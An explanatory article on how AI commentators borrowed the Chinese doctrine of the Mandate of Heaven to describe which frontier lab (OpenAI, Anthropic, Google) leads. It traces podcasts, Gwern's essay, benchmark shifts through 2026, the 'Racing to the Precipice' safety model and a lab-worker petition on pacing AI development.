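# "Mandate of heaven" as a name for the lead among AI labs

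## The Chinese doctrine and how AI Twitter borrowed it

"Mandate of heaven" is a half-joking name for the lead among AI companies. People use it on AI Twitter (the researchers, lab staff, investors and commentators who discuss AI on Twitter, now X) and in the podcasts and newsletters around it. Someone will say that OpenAI has the mandate, or that OpenAI has lost it to Anthropic or Google. Those three are the main frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. The phrase is about three thousand years old and comes from Chinese political thought, where rulers used it to explain why their family had the right to govern and why the previous family no longer did.

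### The Mandate of Heaven

In the eleventh century BCE the Zhou, a people from the west of what is now China, overthrew the Shang kings. The Shang had ruled for 17 generations and claimed divine ancestry, so the Zhou needed to justify taking their place. They did so with *tianming*, "Heaven's command", the doctrine that Heaven (*tian*) picks a worthy ruler and gives him the right to govern everything beneath it. The Shang had once held that right, the Zhou argued, but their last kings had become corrupt, and Heaven had taken the command back and given it to King Wen of Zhou. Wen died before the conquest, and his heirs inherited the claim and overthrew the Shang.

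The Zhou could point to omens. In May 1059 BCE the five planets visible to the naked eye drew closer together than they had in five hundred years, and a few seasons later Halley's Comet appeared. King Wen took at least one of these as a sign of approval. The Zhou also had a precedent, since by their account the Shang had replaced an older house, the Xia, for the same reason. But no bronze inscription from the first centuries of Zhou rule mentions the Xia, so the precedent may be a later addition.

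Four features of the doctrine matter for the AI version. The first is that the Mandate of Heaven has one holder at a time. Chinese writers kept to this even when power was divided. In the later Zhou centuries, the king had little land and no real army, but in public he was still Heaven's eldest son. Meanwhile, the rulers of Qin, one of the states that had outgrown him, were inscribing private claims that their own ancestors had received Heaven's command. After the Han dynasty ended in 220 CE, rival states divided China, and scholars disagreed for centuries about whether the Mandate had gone to Wei or to Shu Han. In the tenth century, the new Song dynasty needed an unbroken succession from the Tang, so Xue Juzheng, an official historian, traced the Mandate through five short-lived regimes, though none had ruled all of China.

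The grant also depended on virtue, which in practice included competence, but it did not require noble birth. Commoners founded both the Han and the Ming dynasties, and people took their success as proof that Heaven had chosen them.

Heaven can withdraw the mandate it gives. The philosopher Mencius took this idea furthest. He ranked the people first and the ruler last, and he saw no real difference between overthrowing a wicked king and punishing an ordinary criminal. Xunzi, writing not much later, accepted rebellion only once a ruler's ineptitude had made it inevitable, and Han Feizi rejected the idea of a just rebellion altogether. But when the last Han emperor announced his abdication, he stated that Heaven's command was never permanent.

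The doctrine of the Mandate of Heaven can explain any outcome after the fact, but it is close to useless for predicting one. Nobody can observe the mandate directly, so people inferred its loss from floods, famines and, above all, defeat. They could tell whether a rebel had received it only once the fighting was over. In a popular Chinese saying, the winner becomes king and the loser becomes an outlaw. Earlier signs were easy to fake. Wang Mang, a minister who seized the throne from the Han, fabricated omens to show that Heaven had chosen him, but the Han house later took the throne back.

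Traditional historians built these ideas into a larger pattern, the dynastic cycle. A new ruler gains the Mandate of Heaven, the country prospers, and the population grows. Then the court becomes corrupt, and a flood or drought that a healthier state would have survived brings famine. The famine leads to revolt, and the victor of the civil war that follows starts the cycle again. John Fairbank, an American historian of China, thought this scheme "a major block to the understanding" of what had driven Chinese history. At best, he wrote, it was a superficial political pattern on top of deeper technological, economic and social change. Morris Rossabi, another historian, complained that it exaggerates the role of emperors and courts and makes the periods without a strong dynasty look unimportant.

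### The borrowing, in order of date

The first use of the phrase about an AI lab is untraced. An obvious candidate is roon (@tszzl), a pseudonymous poster whom *Read the Roon* (Zvi, 2024) introduced as a member of OpenAI's technical staff. Roon's profile once had a line about how the spice must flow, from the novel *Dune*, and "mandate of heaven" is a similar joke, applying a grand idea from an old empire to a software company with a straight face. But without a dated post, a similar style is not enough to credit roon with coining the phrase.

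Roon's habit of deleting tweets also makes the question harder to settle. Zvi quotes him as saying that he deletes a tweet when the risk of miscommunication is high, not because it contains secrets, which he said he would not post in the first place. A joke about which company deserves to rule seems like a strong candidate for deletion under that policy, so the record of who said what may be thinnest where the phrase was most actively used.

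The phrase was in written use by 2024, a year when OpenAI gave people reasons to argue both for and against its holding the mandate. In May, Fortune (2024) reported the resignation of Jan Leike, who led the company's work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He left a couple of days after Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and his co-lead on the Superalignment team, and wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about core priorities for quite some time. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, warned in an essay that year that OpenAI would eventually lose the Mandate of Heaven for good because it had purged safety-minded people.

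In December, OpenAI unveiled its o3 models, which reason at length before they answer. Goldman (2024), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’*, asked in the headline whether this was artificial general intelligence (AGI). A month later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its r1 model, and many people panicked that China had caught up. Zvi, in *GPT-5*, later described that panic as a mistake, because r1 was a good model but substantially behind the frontier.

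The podcast *ChinaTalk* turned the joke into a ranking on 7 February 2025, when it released an episode with an "AI mandate of heaven tier list". *SemiAnalysis + Asianometry on the AI Mandate of Heaven* (Schneider, 2025) lists the speakers as Dylan Patel and Doug O'Laughlin of SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip industry; Jon, who makes the Asianometry videos on technology and business; and the host, Jordan Schneider. Schneider said the four had way too much fun in the conversation, which also covered data center spending and who might succeed Tim Cook at Apple.

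The episode notes do not give the placings, but they do show that the podcasters used a tier list, a ranking style that video-game players made popular. It sorts competitors into grades, and each grade can hold any number of them. The podcasters kept the imperial title even though three labs could share the top grade, or none could be in it. A Chinese court historian like Xue Juzheng could not have used this format, because his job was to reduce the succession to one name at a time.

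Four months later they did it again. In *Dylan, Doug, Jon on AI Mandate of Heaven + Ezra Beef*, dated 4 June, Schneider (2025) billed the segment as "our quarterly AI mandate of heaven update" and promised a lot of movement since the last one. The notes again have no rankings. The word "quarterly" is part of the humor, because the Zhou dynasty lasted nearly eight hundred years, while these four men were reassessing the mandate about as often as a listed company reports its earnings. It also suggests how fast the lead seemed to change hands, or at least how fast commentators were willing to say that it had.

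The best-documented use comes from August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5. Expectations had been enormous and the launch went badly. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, described OpenAI's standing as having fallen dramatically by the end of the night. He pointed to the betting site Polymarket, where traders were wagering on which company would have the best model at the end of the month; OpenAI's odds dropped from 75%. Within days, people in Washington who hardly used AI were asking a policy specialist, Dave Kasten, what would happen now that GPT-5 had failed. (He did not think it had.)

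Zvi quotes the commentator Daniel Eth on this mood. Eth thought that once another lab released a model better than GPT-5, the story could quickly change from AI hitting a wall to "OpenAI has lost the Mandate of Heaven". He listed Anthropic, DeepMind (Google's AI lab) and xAI (Elon Musk's) as possible new holders.

Eth was predicting what other people would say, not asserting that OpenAI had lost anything, and he could write most of the sentence before knowing which company it would be about. People who say "AI is hitting a wall" blame the technology, while people who say "OpenAI has lost the Mandate of Heaven" blame one company and assume that the technology is still advancing and the lead is still worth having. The same disappointing launch can support either story, depending on what a competitor does next. This is close to Fairbank's worry about the dynastic cycle. Zvi complained that month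 that people had focused on one company's stumble and missed the rapid underlying progress at OpenAI and elsewhere.

The podcast Transistor Radio titled one episode *OpenAI Loses the Mandate, Railroad Bubble = AI Bubble*. Its hosts are the same group, Jon, O'Laughlin and Patel, as ChinaTalk's notes to another episode show. The streaming site Anghami lists the episode without a date, beside two holiday specials, one of them for the tenth anniversary of Joe Weisenthal's run as a podcast host. That suggests the end of 2025, though its position in a playlist is weak evidence. The title no longer includes "of Heaven", evidently because the hosts trusted their listeners to know which mandate they meant.

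### What people mean by it

These speakers use the phrase in different senses. The plainest is that a lab has the best model. In Eth's imagined story, the mandate moves when another lab releases a stronger one. This sense keeps the idea of a single holder who can lose favor at any time. It drops virtue, since nobody asks whether the winner deserved to win. It also mostly drops the long wait for a verdict, because test scores come out on the day of the release and Polymarket's traders could bet on the answer beforehand.

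Gwern's essay is an example of a slower-changing meaning, in which the lab with the mandate is the one where the best researchers want to work. Something like virtue matters again here, but as a means to an end, because a lab that treats its principles as disposable loses people and later the lead. The damage shows up late, as it did with a dynasty, because a company can keep releasing work that its departed staff began. This meaning doesn't fit well with the idea of a single holder, since good researchers are spread across several labs at once and some of them start new ones.

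People also say that an individual leader, such as OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, has the mandate. They may mean his stature, or just that things keep going his way. This is the meaning closest to the Chinese original, in which Heaven chose King Wen himself and the dynasty followed from him. It is also the hardest to document with a dated example. In this sense luck replaces virtue, and people judge who has the mandate after the fact even more than usual. After Liu Bang, who was not an aristocrat, won the civil war that followed the fall of the Qin, writers gave him a magical birth and later divine ancestors. Admirers of a technology founder do something similar when they decide, after a product succeeds, that he was always gifted.

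The strongest meaning is moral. In this sense, the lab with the mandate is the one that ought to build the most powerful AI. Leike's resignation is the best illustration, although he didn't use the phrase. He complained that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." The Zhou made the same sort of charge against the Shang, that the incumbent still has the throne and may still be the strongest power, but no longer deserves the position. The moral sense keeps the ideas that the mandate depends on virtue and can be withdrawn, but it has no agreed judge. A Chinese dynasty that had lost Heaven's favor eventually lost a war, which settled the matter, whereas a lab could behave badly for years and go on winning. People who use the phrase in the moral sense would then name a different company from people who use it for the lab with the best model.

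Something like that happened with GPT-5. Zvi agreed with everyone else that OpenAI had botched the release, with a broken system for routing questions between models and limits that annoyed users. But he also thought that GPT-5-Thinking and GPT-5-Pro were the best available models in their classes, and that use of OpenAI's models had risen after the launch. Marcus saw a collapse in OpenAI's reputation. If someone had said that week that OpenAI had lost the mandate, they would have been wrong about its models, by Zvi's account, but roughly right about its reputation. Readers could not have learned from the claim whether OpenAI ought to lead.

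Someone who jokes that a lab has the mandate gets some of the force of "they deserve to win" without having to defend that claim. If a critic objects, he can say he only meant that the lab's latest model is very good, or that he was obviously kidding. He doesn't have to give reasons, because in the doctrine the decision is Heaven's, or say what would change his mind, because Heaven can withdraw the mandate at any time. Eth's version is the most guarded because he predicts the joke as an imagined quotation from someone else, which commits him to no view of OpenAI.

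This cover is most useful to people who work at the labs. An OpenAI employee who writes that OpenAI has the mandate of heaven is saying something close to a claim that his company has earned the right to lead the world into AGI, but most of his readers will laugh and scroll on. If he made that claim in plain words, reporters would quote him, rivals would respond, and his employer might object.

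## How the mandate is said to pass from one lab to another

Gwern's 2024 essay *Is OpenAI OK?*, which he has since amended, is the fullest account of how a lab could lose the mandate. He argues that a lab can lose its lead years before anyone outside notices.

### Gwern's argument

Gwern writes that around 2020 OpenAI had far fewer resources than DeepMind, Google Brain or Facebook's AI lab, and that its advantage was research taste, the ability to choose a research direction that will work before anyone has proved it. Sutskever, Alec Radford, Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei and a few others bet on scaling (training the same kind of model with much more data and computation) just as it began to work. Gwern contrasts them with Baidu, the Chinese search company. Its researchers published the first modern paper on scaling laws, the regular way models improve as they grow, and he asks where Baidu is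 now.

Most of the people with that taste then left, several of them to found Anthropic. Those who stayed had reasons to stay quiet. By Gwern's account, OpenAI's management could confiscate the vested equity of employees who left, or forbid them to sell it, and according to an amendment, it could still forbid sales in July 2025. He also thinks that a lab loses capability when it drives out safety researchers. These researchers helped develop the training on human feedback that made chatbots useful, so a lab without them may release products faster this year but have fewer ideas later.

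Outsiders would see little of this for a long time. Once somebody has proved that scaling works, any rich company can keep doing it, as OpenAI by now could. It could report bigger revenue for years while its lead shrank and its defenders blamed the product cycle. Eventually a new method would arrive that OpenAI lacked the taste to spot. Then the mandate "shifts elsewhere, irreversibly", and OpenAI becomes just another place to work. Gwern considers the shift permanent because he thinks the culture of a startup or research group mostly declines from its peak at the founding.

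Gwern describes two possible worlds. In one, OpenAI has lost many good researchers, but it doesn't much matter and the company keeps accelerating faster than everyone else. In the other, OpenAI is like someone who has received a fatal dose of radiation and doesn't know it. He thinks there are few worlds in between, and he suggests checking the news against both.

By his reasoning, a new research direction from OpenAI would favor the healthy world. Departures to rivals and better models from labs with less money favor the other one. In his amendments, he cites the researcher Kingma joining Anthropic and the Claude 3.5 models. Revenue is nearly useless as evidence because it goes up in both worlds.

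Gwern also considers the objection that the rest of the way to AGI may be mostly engineering, data and regulatory capture. He grants that even a "braindead" OpenAI might get there by coasting, but he doubts it would be first, because better ways to scale probably exist and a lab without taste would adopt them only after someone else had shown that they worked.

### From Gemini 3 to Claude Code

In late 2025 the news started to look like Gwern's second world. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November and put it into Search the same day. *Google releases its heavily hyped Gemini 3 AI in a sweeping rollout* (Goldman, 2025) noted that OpenAI had failed to overshadow Google this time, since many observers had found GPT-5 underwhelming. Google's claim to the lead rested on benchmarks, the standard tests labs use to compare models.

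Sam Altman reacted with a "code red", telling teams in an internal memo to concentrate on the quality of ChatGPT and delay other products (Wrede, 2025, *Google raises AI stakes as OpenAI struggles to stay on top*). Google had had its own code red over ChatGPT three years earlier. Adrian Cox, an analyst at Deutsche Bank Research, told Wrede on 8 December that Google would very probably have the leading model at least into the next year.

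Google had lost its lead by January, when the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched a new version of its Intelligence Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 ranked first with 50 points, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 second with 49, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro third with 48.

By then people on AI Twitter were mostly talking about Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. On 13 January Dan Shipper, who writes for the newsletter Every, had about 20 founders over for dinner and asked what they used every day. Almost all the programmers said Claude Code with Opus 4.5, and one preferred OpenAI's Codex. Shipper added in *OpenAI Has Some Catching Up to Do* (2026) that the room would have been split a month earlier, and that everyone would have been using GPT models a year earlier.

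The last two figures are Shipper's guesses about dinners he didn't hold, and 20 founders at a newsletter's office are not a representative sample. Shipper admits they are a narrow slice of the market, but he trusts it because the same slice was excited about ChatGPT when it first came out.

### January 2026 by several measures

Anthropic's admirers could also point to revenue. In *Claude Code, Claude Cowork and Codex #5*, Zvi quotes Doug O'Laughlin of SemiAnalysis, whose forecast that winter had Anthropic adding more revenue every month than OpenAI. OpenAI's total revenue was still larger at that point. *The Anthropic Trajectory* (2026), an unsigned blog post and so a weak source, says Anthropic passed OpenAI in annualized revenue in April, with $30 billion to OpenAI's roughly $25 billion.

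The latest public user figures before January were more than 800 million a week for ChatGPT and more than 650 million a month for the Gemini app. Weekly users also count as monthly users, so ChatGPT was clearly ahead. But Google was catching up. Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?*, from early 2026, described Google's market share as expanding rapidly.

| Measure, around January 2026 | Leader | Evidence | Source |
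|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark rank | OpenAI | 50 points, against 49 for Anthropic and 48 for Google | The Decoder |
| Number of users | OpenAI | over 800 million weekly, against Gemini's 650 million monthly | Wrede |
| Growth in market share | Google, probably | a description without figures | Nonzero |
| Revenue added | Anthropic | a SemiAnalysis forecast | *Claude Code, Claude Cowork and Codex #5* |
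| Programmers' preference | Anthropic | nearly all the programmers at one dinner | Every |

There was evidence that month to support giving the mandate to any of the three labs. But Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), an overview of the industry in the second quarter, describes a near-consensus among insiders in late 2025 and early 2026 that Anthropic had pulled ahead in the areas that mattered.

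That consensus sided with the programmers over the benchmark, which isn't surprising, since many of the people who discuss AI for a living also write code and were judging by the tools they used. A better reason to favor coding ability is that coding agents speed up AI research itself, so a lead there could matter more than one point on an index. But nobody had agreed on that standard in advance, and in November, when Google seemed to be winning, people had been talking about benchmarks.

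### OpenAI's return

In February the benchmark ranking came to match the insiders' view. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* already warned in its headline that a new OpenAI coding model was looming. Axios' *The race to catch Claude* (2026), published on 26 February, opened by cautioning that supremacy can be fleeting. Soon afterwards, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi's Mic Works!*, host Nathan Labenz summed up his conversation with Zvi by saying that Anthropic was probably slightly ahead, with OpenAI neck and neck. Zvi thought Google was the most likely of the three to fall out of the top tier, a few months after Gemini 3 had set off the code red.

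OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April. Second Thoughts reports that people widely considered it equal to Claude Opus 4.7, and that many insiders were going back to OpenAI for coding and research while keeping Claude for brainstorming and writing. Meanwhile, Anthropic had frequent outages, and its attempts to save computing capacity had accidentally made Claude Code dumber at least three times. Second Thoughts judged the race "too close to call". Investors either disagreed or were slower to change their view. On 29 May, Fortune reported that Anthropic had passed OpenAI with a valuation of $965 billion.

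Anthropic took a clear benchmark lead on 9 June with Claude Fable 5. By 17 July the lead had almost gone. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) put Fable 5 at 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 59, and Sol led the firm's separate index for coding agents by 80 to 77. Six labs had a model above 50, including Meta and two Chinese companies, but Google did not.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got three different results on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index in September. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* records the first, in which Astra performed about as well as its predecessor, Sol. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the index, adding harder tasks and giving more weight to private tests that labs can't train for. This put Astra four points above Sol and second to Claude Fable 5.1. Five days later, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6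 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported Astra six points above Sol and level with Fable at 53.

The firm had sensible reasons for the revision and had been planning a larger update for months. But the revision affected which lab seemed to hold the mandate by this ranking. OpenAI went from a disappointing release to a share of first place within days because the testers had changed the test. For the same reason, Fable 5.1's score of 53 in September doesn't mean it was worse than Fable 5, which scored 60 in July.

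The index changed again in October. On the new version, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, Astra at 57 and Google's best model, Gemini 4 Argon, at 50. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, with another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, at 60. Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, but it cost $26.54 per task, the most of the 73 models the firm had priced.

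A benchmark from SemiAnalysis puts OpenAI in the lead instead. It covers fields such as chip design, biology and finance, and the best model passed only 12% of the problems when the benchmark launched on 1 November. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3%, Fable 5.2 scored 16.4% and Google's best model scored 10.9%. They wrote on 26 November that Twitter users had nevertheless been "dumping on" Astra and praising Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Neon, which some people were calling the best in the world.

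At the end of November, Anthropic was ahead on the Intelligence Index, OpenAI was ahead on the SemiAnalysis benchmark, and a good part of AI Twitter favored Google. Dylan Patel, from the *ChinaTalk* tier lists, and his three co-writers at SemiAnalysis think opinion on Twitter mostly reflects how pleasant a model is to work with, because few influencers have problems hard enough to push the best models to their limits.

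That may be right, but they call Astra bad at software engineering in their own subtitle, and many of those people use it for software engineering. Artificial Analysis also found no improvement in coding over the previous Astra. A programmer who disliked the new model could have been accurately describing how it performed on his own work.

### Models that the public cannot test

All these rankings cover only models that outsiders can use, and in spring 2026 Anthropic was holding back a better one, Claude Mythos. Zvi writes in *AI #162* that Anthropic did so because it considered the model dangerous, the model was very expensive to run, and the company wanted people who defend computer systems to have it first.

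This changes what the April tie meant. People were comparing OpenAI's best public model with Anthropic's second-best model, while Anthropic's engineers, as Second Thoughts points out, were already working with Mythos. The public got a model of that class only on 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5, and it went straight to the top of the Intelligence Index, four points clear. For more than a month, then, anyone who called the race even on the strength of public models was probably wrong about the labs themselves. (OpenAI could have been holding something back as well. Outsiders had no way to know.)

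Even a release doesn't completely settle which lab leads. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with added safeguards, which pass some questions on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. On one test of office work, this happened in 2% of tasks. Kan and colleagues think such safeguards lowered the overall scores of both Fable 5.2 and Astra on the SemiAnalysis benchmark, which has sections on cybersecurity and biology. A low score there can therefore result from safeguards rather than a lack of ability.

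Public judgments about who holds the mandate are therefore at least weeks late, and the people best placed to correct them work at the labs and mostly can't say what they know. Gwern expected outsiders to be slow to notice a lab's decay, but in the case of Mythos they were slow to notice a lead.

### Does the record support Gwern?

Some of his account matches what happened. In the winter of 2025–26, OpenAI had over 800 million weekly users and an internal emergency, which is close to the combination he described. The lab that overtook it was Anthropic, the first place on his list of where the visionaries would go. The coding agent is also a decent candidate for the next big thing that OpenAI was late to see. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025 as a program for the terminal, when other companies were putting agents in a sidebar of the code editor. The publication Every called that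 a bold bet, and choosing such a bet before it is known to work takes research taste.

The word "irreversibly" holds up much worse, because OpenAI drew level in April, came within a point in July, tied for first in September and led a serious benchmark in November.

Google is even harder to reconcile with the claim that research culture only declines from its founding peak. If that were true, a huge company more than 25 years old should have been unable to recover, and Kan and colleagues concede that they had predicted Gemini's demise earlier in the year. Google's best score on the Intelligence Index then rose from 50 to 60 in three weeks, and the test had not changed.

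Gwern's defenders can reasonably answer that he never gave a date, and that he said OpenAI could go on succeeding for a long time along a path that others had proved. Anthropic had proved the coding agent by April 2026, and a lab without taste can still copy a proven product if it has a great deal of money. Second Thoughts cites one estimate that OpenAI had contracted for twice as much future data center capacity as Anthropic. On this view, the real test is the next new method, which hasn't come yet. They could add that Gwern's measure was where the best researchers choose to work, which no benchmark tracks.

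Little evidence could then count against his view. If falling behind is a symptom of rot and catching up is just inertia, only an original idea from OpenAI could suggest that the lab is healthy.

OpenAI introduced reasoning models with o1 in September 2024, after Sutskever had left, and O'Laughlin lists o1 among the field's main breakthroughs. A defender can reply that people who later left had started that work. This is harder to say of Astra, which came two years later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and says that the model has already helped solve long-standing open problems.

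Astra also matched Fable 5.1 in September with about a third of the output tokens (the chunks of text a model generates) and at about 40% of the cost per task. A lab relying on its money would more likely have built a model that needed more tokens than its rival's. This suggests that the company hasn't run out of ideas, though it doesn't prove that it has taste.

Gwern's weakest claim is probably that there are few possible outcomes between a healthy OpenAI and a dying one, because OpenAI's position in 2026 looks like one of those outcomes. OpenAI lost a lead it had held for about three years, partly for the reasons he gave, and then became one of two or three labs that keep overtaking each other.

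A lead could still become permanent for reasons that have little to do with culture. The lab with the best model can use it to speed up research, build a better model and pull away. Second Thoughts said in the spring that this was starting to matter, and Anthropic's private use of Mythos was the obvious case. So far the effect on public rankings has been small. Fable 5 opened a four-point lead in June, but five weeks later the lead was down to one point.

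## What the phrase implies about the race between labs

If only one lab can have the mandate, any lab that gains it must take it from another. Part of the competition works this way: when a star researcher moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, OpenAI has one fewer. But the labs can share much of what they compete for. In spring 2026, for instance, many insiders were using models from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

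### Can belief in a lead create one?

Even a mistaken belief that one lab is winning could help that lab win. Suppose people on AI Twitter decide that Anthropic has the mandate. Researchers who want to work with the best model, and to own shares they expect to rise, apply there. Investors accept a smaller stake for the same money. Anthropic buys more computing power, its new staff train a better model, and it takes the lead that people thought it already had.

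Nobody seems to have measured this loop, and the indirect evidence is mixed. In the 2024 exchange about roon that Zvi Mowshowitz preserved, one person predicted that if OpenAI paused, a less responsible company would take its place and capital would follow. That is a plausible guess about investors, but it is untested. Anthropic's valuation did pass OpenAI's in May 2026, a few months after insiders had decided that Anthropic was ahead, which is consistent with the loop. But revenue explains the valuation at least as well, and if the loop were strong, OpenAI shouldn't have been able to catch up in April.

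Hiring is no clearer a sign of who has the mandate. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) lists the signatures on a petition that lab employees published in July 2026. Jan Leike signed as an Anthropic employee, but he had left OpenAI over safety, not because it was losing. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, signed as chief scientist of Thinking Machines, a much smaller company that hardly anyone would say has the mandate.

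Capital does not always go to the lab seen as leading, because a government can fund one that nobody thinks is in front. *Mandate of AI* (Afra Wang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4 model drew much less attention that spring than expected. The Chinese company still had a new valuation of $50 billion, and the lead investor was a state fund set up to finance the chip industry.

A perceived lead may also influence what rivals try to build. Almost every Chinese lab Wang visited treated coding as a top priority, partly because the contest between ChatGPT and Claude had defined what counted as the frontier. It is unclear whether this helps the leaders, since imitators could also erode their advantage.

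### *Racing to the Precipice*

A more serious worry is that a race for one prize makes the competitors careless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

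Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins. For a team with e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by D, the follower can overtake a leader that chooses safety s only by dropping its own safety below s − D. Winning that way is worth about s − D to the follower, while staying behind is worth s(1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by how much the follower values that. The two are equal when s = D/e. If s is higher, the follower will cut its own safety to win, so the leader settles at D/e, or at 1 if the lead is at least as big as the enmity.

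With enmity e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If the leader chose 0.3, the follower could win with just under 0.1, and it would prefer a nearly 10% chance of success to nothing. With a lead of 0.05, safety falls to 0.05 and the chance of disaster rises to 95%. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level in both cases. In the model, a close race between bitter rivals is therefore the most dangerous kind, though these numbers aren't forecasts.

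"Racing to the Precipice" is much older than the joke about the mandate, but its model applies to it. Someone who really believed that only one lab could hold the mandate would have an enmity close to 1, because a rival's victory would leave them nothing worth having. Armstrong and colleagues recommend lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. Talk of a mandate probably raises it slightly, at least among people who forget that it's a joke.

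Their more surprising result comes from comparing races in which no team knows any team's capability (including its own), each team knows only its own, or every team knows every team's capability. The table gives the chance of disaster from their formulas for some sample values. The highest possible capability is μ, so a high μ means that skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners.

| Race | Nobody knows anything | Each team knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
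|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

If a team doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, each cut in safety only slightly improves its chance of winning and adds risk in all the cases where it would have won anyway. When teams know only their own capability, mostly the weak ones take risks, so a reckless winner is likely only if every team is weak. When all capabilities are public, even a very strong leader has to take risks if a rival is right behind it. However, Armstrong and colleagues found that full openness can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skill matters little, as the last row shows.

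In the model, two fierce rivals who know they are nearly level take almost no precautions. Taken literally, that is an argument against public rankings such as the Intelligence Index, which showed a near-tie in July. But labs probably learn little from the index, because each can test its rivals' public models on the day they come out. The index also leaves out any model that a lab keeps to itself, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and there is no way to convert a point on the index into a value of D.

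The model's assumptions also fit 2026 poorly. It has one finish line, whereas the labs have been overtaking each other every few weeks and none has won for good. That could change if one lab's AI began improving itself much faster than the others'. In the model, all the teams also have the same enmity and a fixed capability. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller model could vary the enmity, make the information fuzzy and let the race develop over time.

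The model also treats safety purely as a disadvantage to a lab. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, argues that labs underinvest in safety even from a selfish point of view, and that more of it would help them sell their products. If so, labs could take some precautions without putting themselves at a disadvantage. Still, people inside the labs describe something close to the trade-off in the model. In the comments that akrolsmir copied, Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic writes that the pace of AI pressures labs to cut corners on safety. Jon Wolverton of Google has the impression that competition makes all the labs minimize their work on catastrophic risks.

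The model's most important assumption is that the teams can't make a deal. Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements as a way out, though secrecy can make them harder to reach. Jeff Klingner of Google, another petitioner, thinks coordination becomes possible once people at all the labs, in China and the US, see that the others also want to slow down. Knowing that rivals want to slow down is different from knowing how capable they are, which is the dangerous knowledge in the model. A lab could therefore be open about its willingness to slow down and still keep its best results private.

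### Inevitability

In early 2024 roon, an OpenAI employee who posts online, wrote that almost nothing needed to change for AGI to arrive, and that worrying about the timing was "idle anxiety, outside your control." He added that he, half his colleagues and Sam Altman "could drop dead and AGI would still happen." He thought that if he felt no control over it, nobody else should either.

Mowshowitz agreed that most people shouldn't spend their days fretting about AGI if they can't affect it, but he disagreed that nobody can. He argued that AGI takes a great deal of money and many highly talented people, so society could plausibly prevent or redirect it. He suspected that roon himself might be able to slow it down if he tried.

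Roon then softened his position. He told Connor Leahy, the founder of the AI company Conjecture, that Leahy was obviously not powerless, and said that he himself had taken worries about deployment to OpenAI's leadership. On 7 March he defended his work as a duty and compared it to Oppenheimer's, writing that an Oppenheimer who hesitated would have ceded the bomb to the Germans. Mowshowitz pointed out that the Germans never got close to building one. The example therefore hurts roon's argument more than it helps, since it shows that fear of a rival can keep a project going even when the rival is far behind.

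Inevitability also fits badly with the idea of a mandate. If AGI will arrive on schedule whoever builds it, it matters much less which lab is ahead. A lab that is far ahead could also slow down for a while without losing the race. One of roon's critics made nearly this point in 2024, when he put OpenAI's lead at more than a year and said that fewer than 200 people at the forefront were irreplaceable. People who say that their lab has the mandate but that nobody can affect the pace are claiming a leader's importance while denying the responsibility that comes with it.

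Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* is harsher about executives such as Altman, who warn of catastrophe while racing to build the technology. It calls this "politics masked as predictions."

In July 2026 roon signed the petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

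Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as something to use if slowing down ever became necessary; the workers did not ask for a slowdown now. That wording helped attract senior people, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It also drew criticism from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wanted a plain request for the option to stop before automated research got out of control.

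Mowshowitz quotes one early count, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that put the signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Only a minority signed, although the organizers seem to have concentrated on well-known names.

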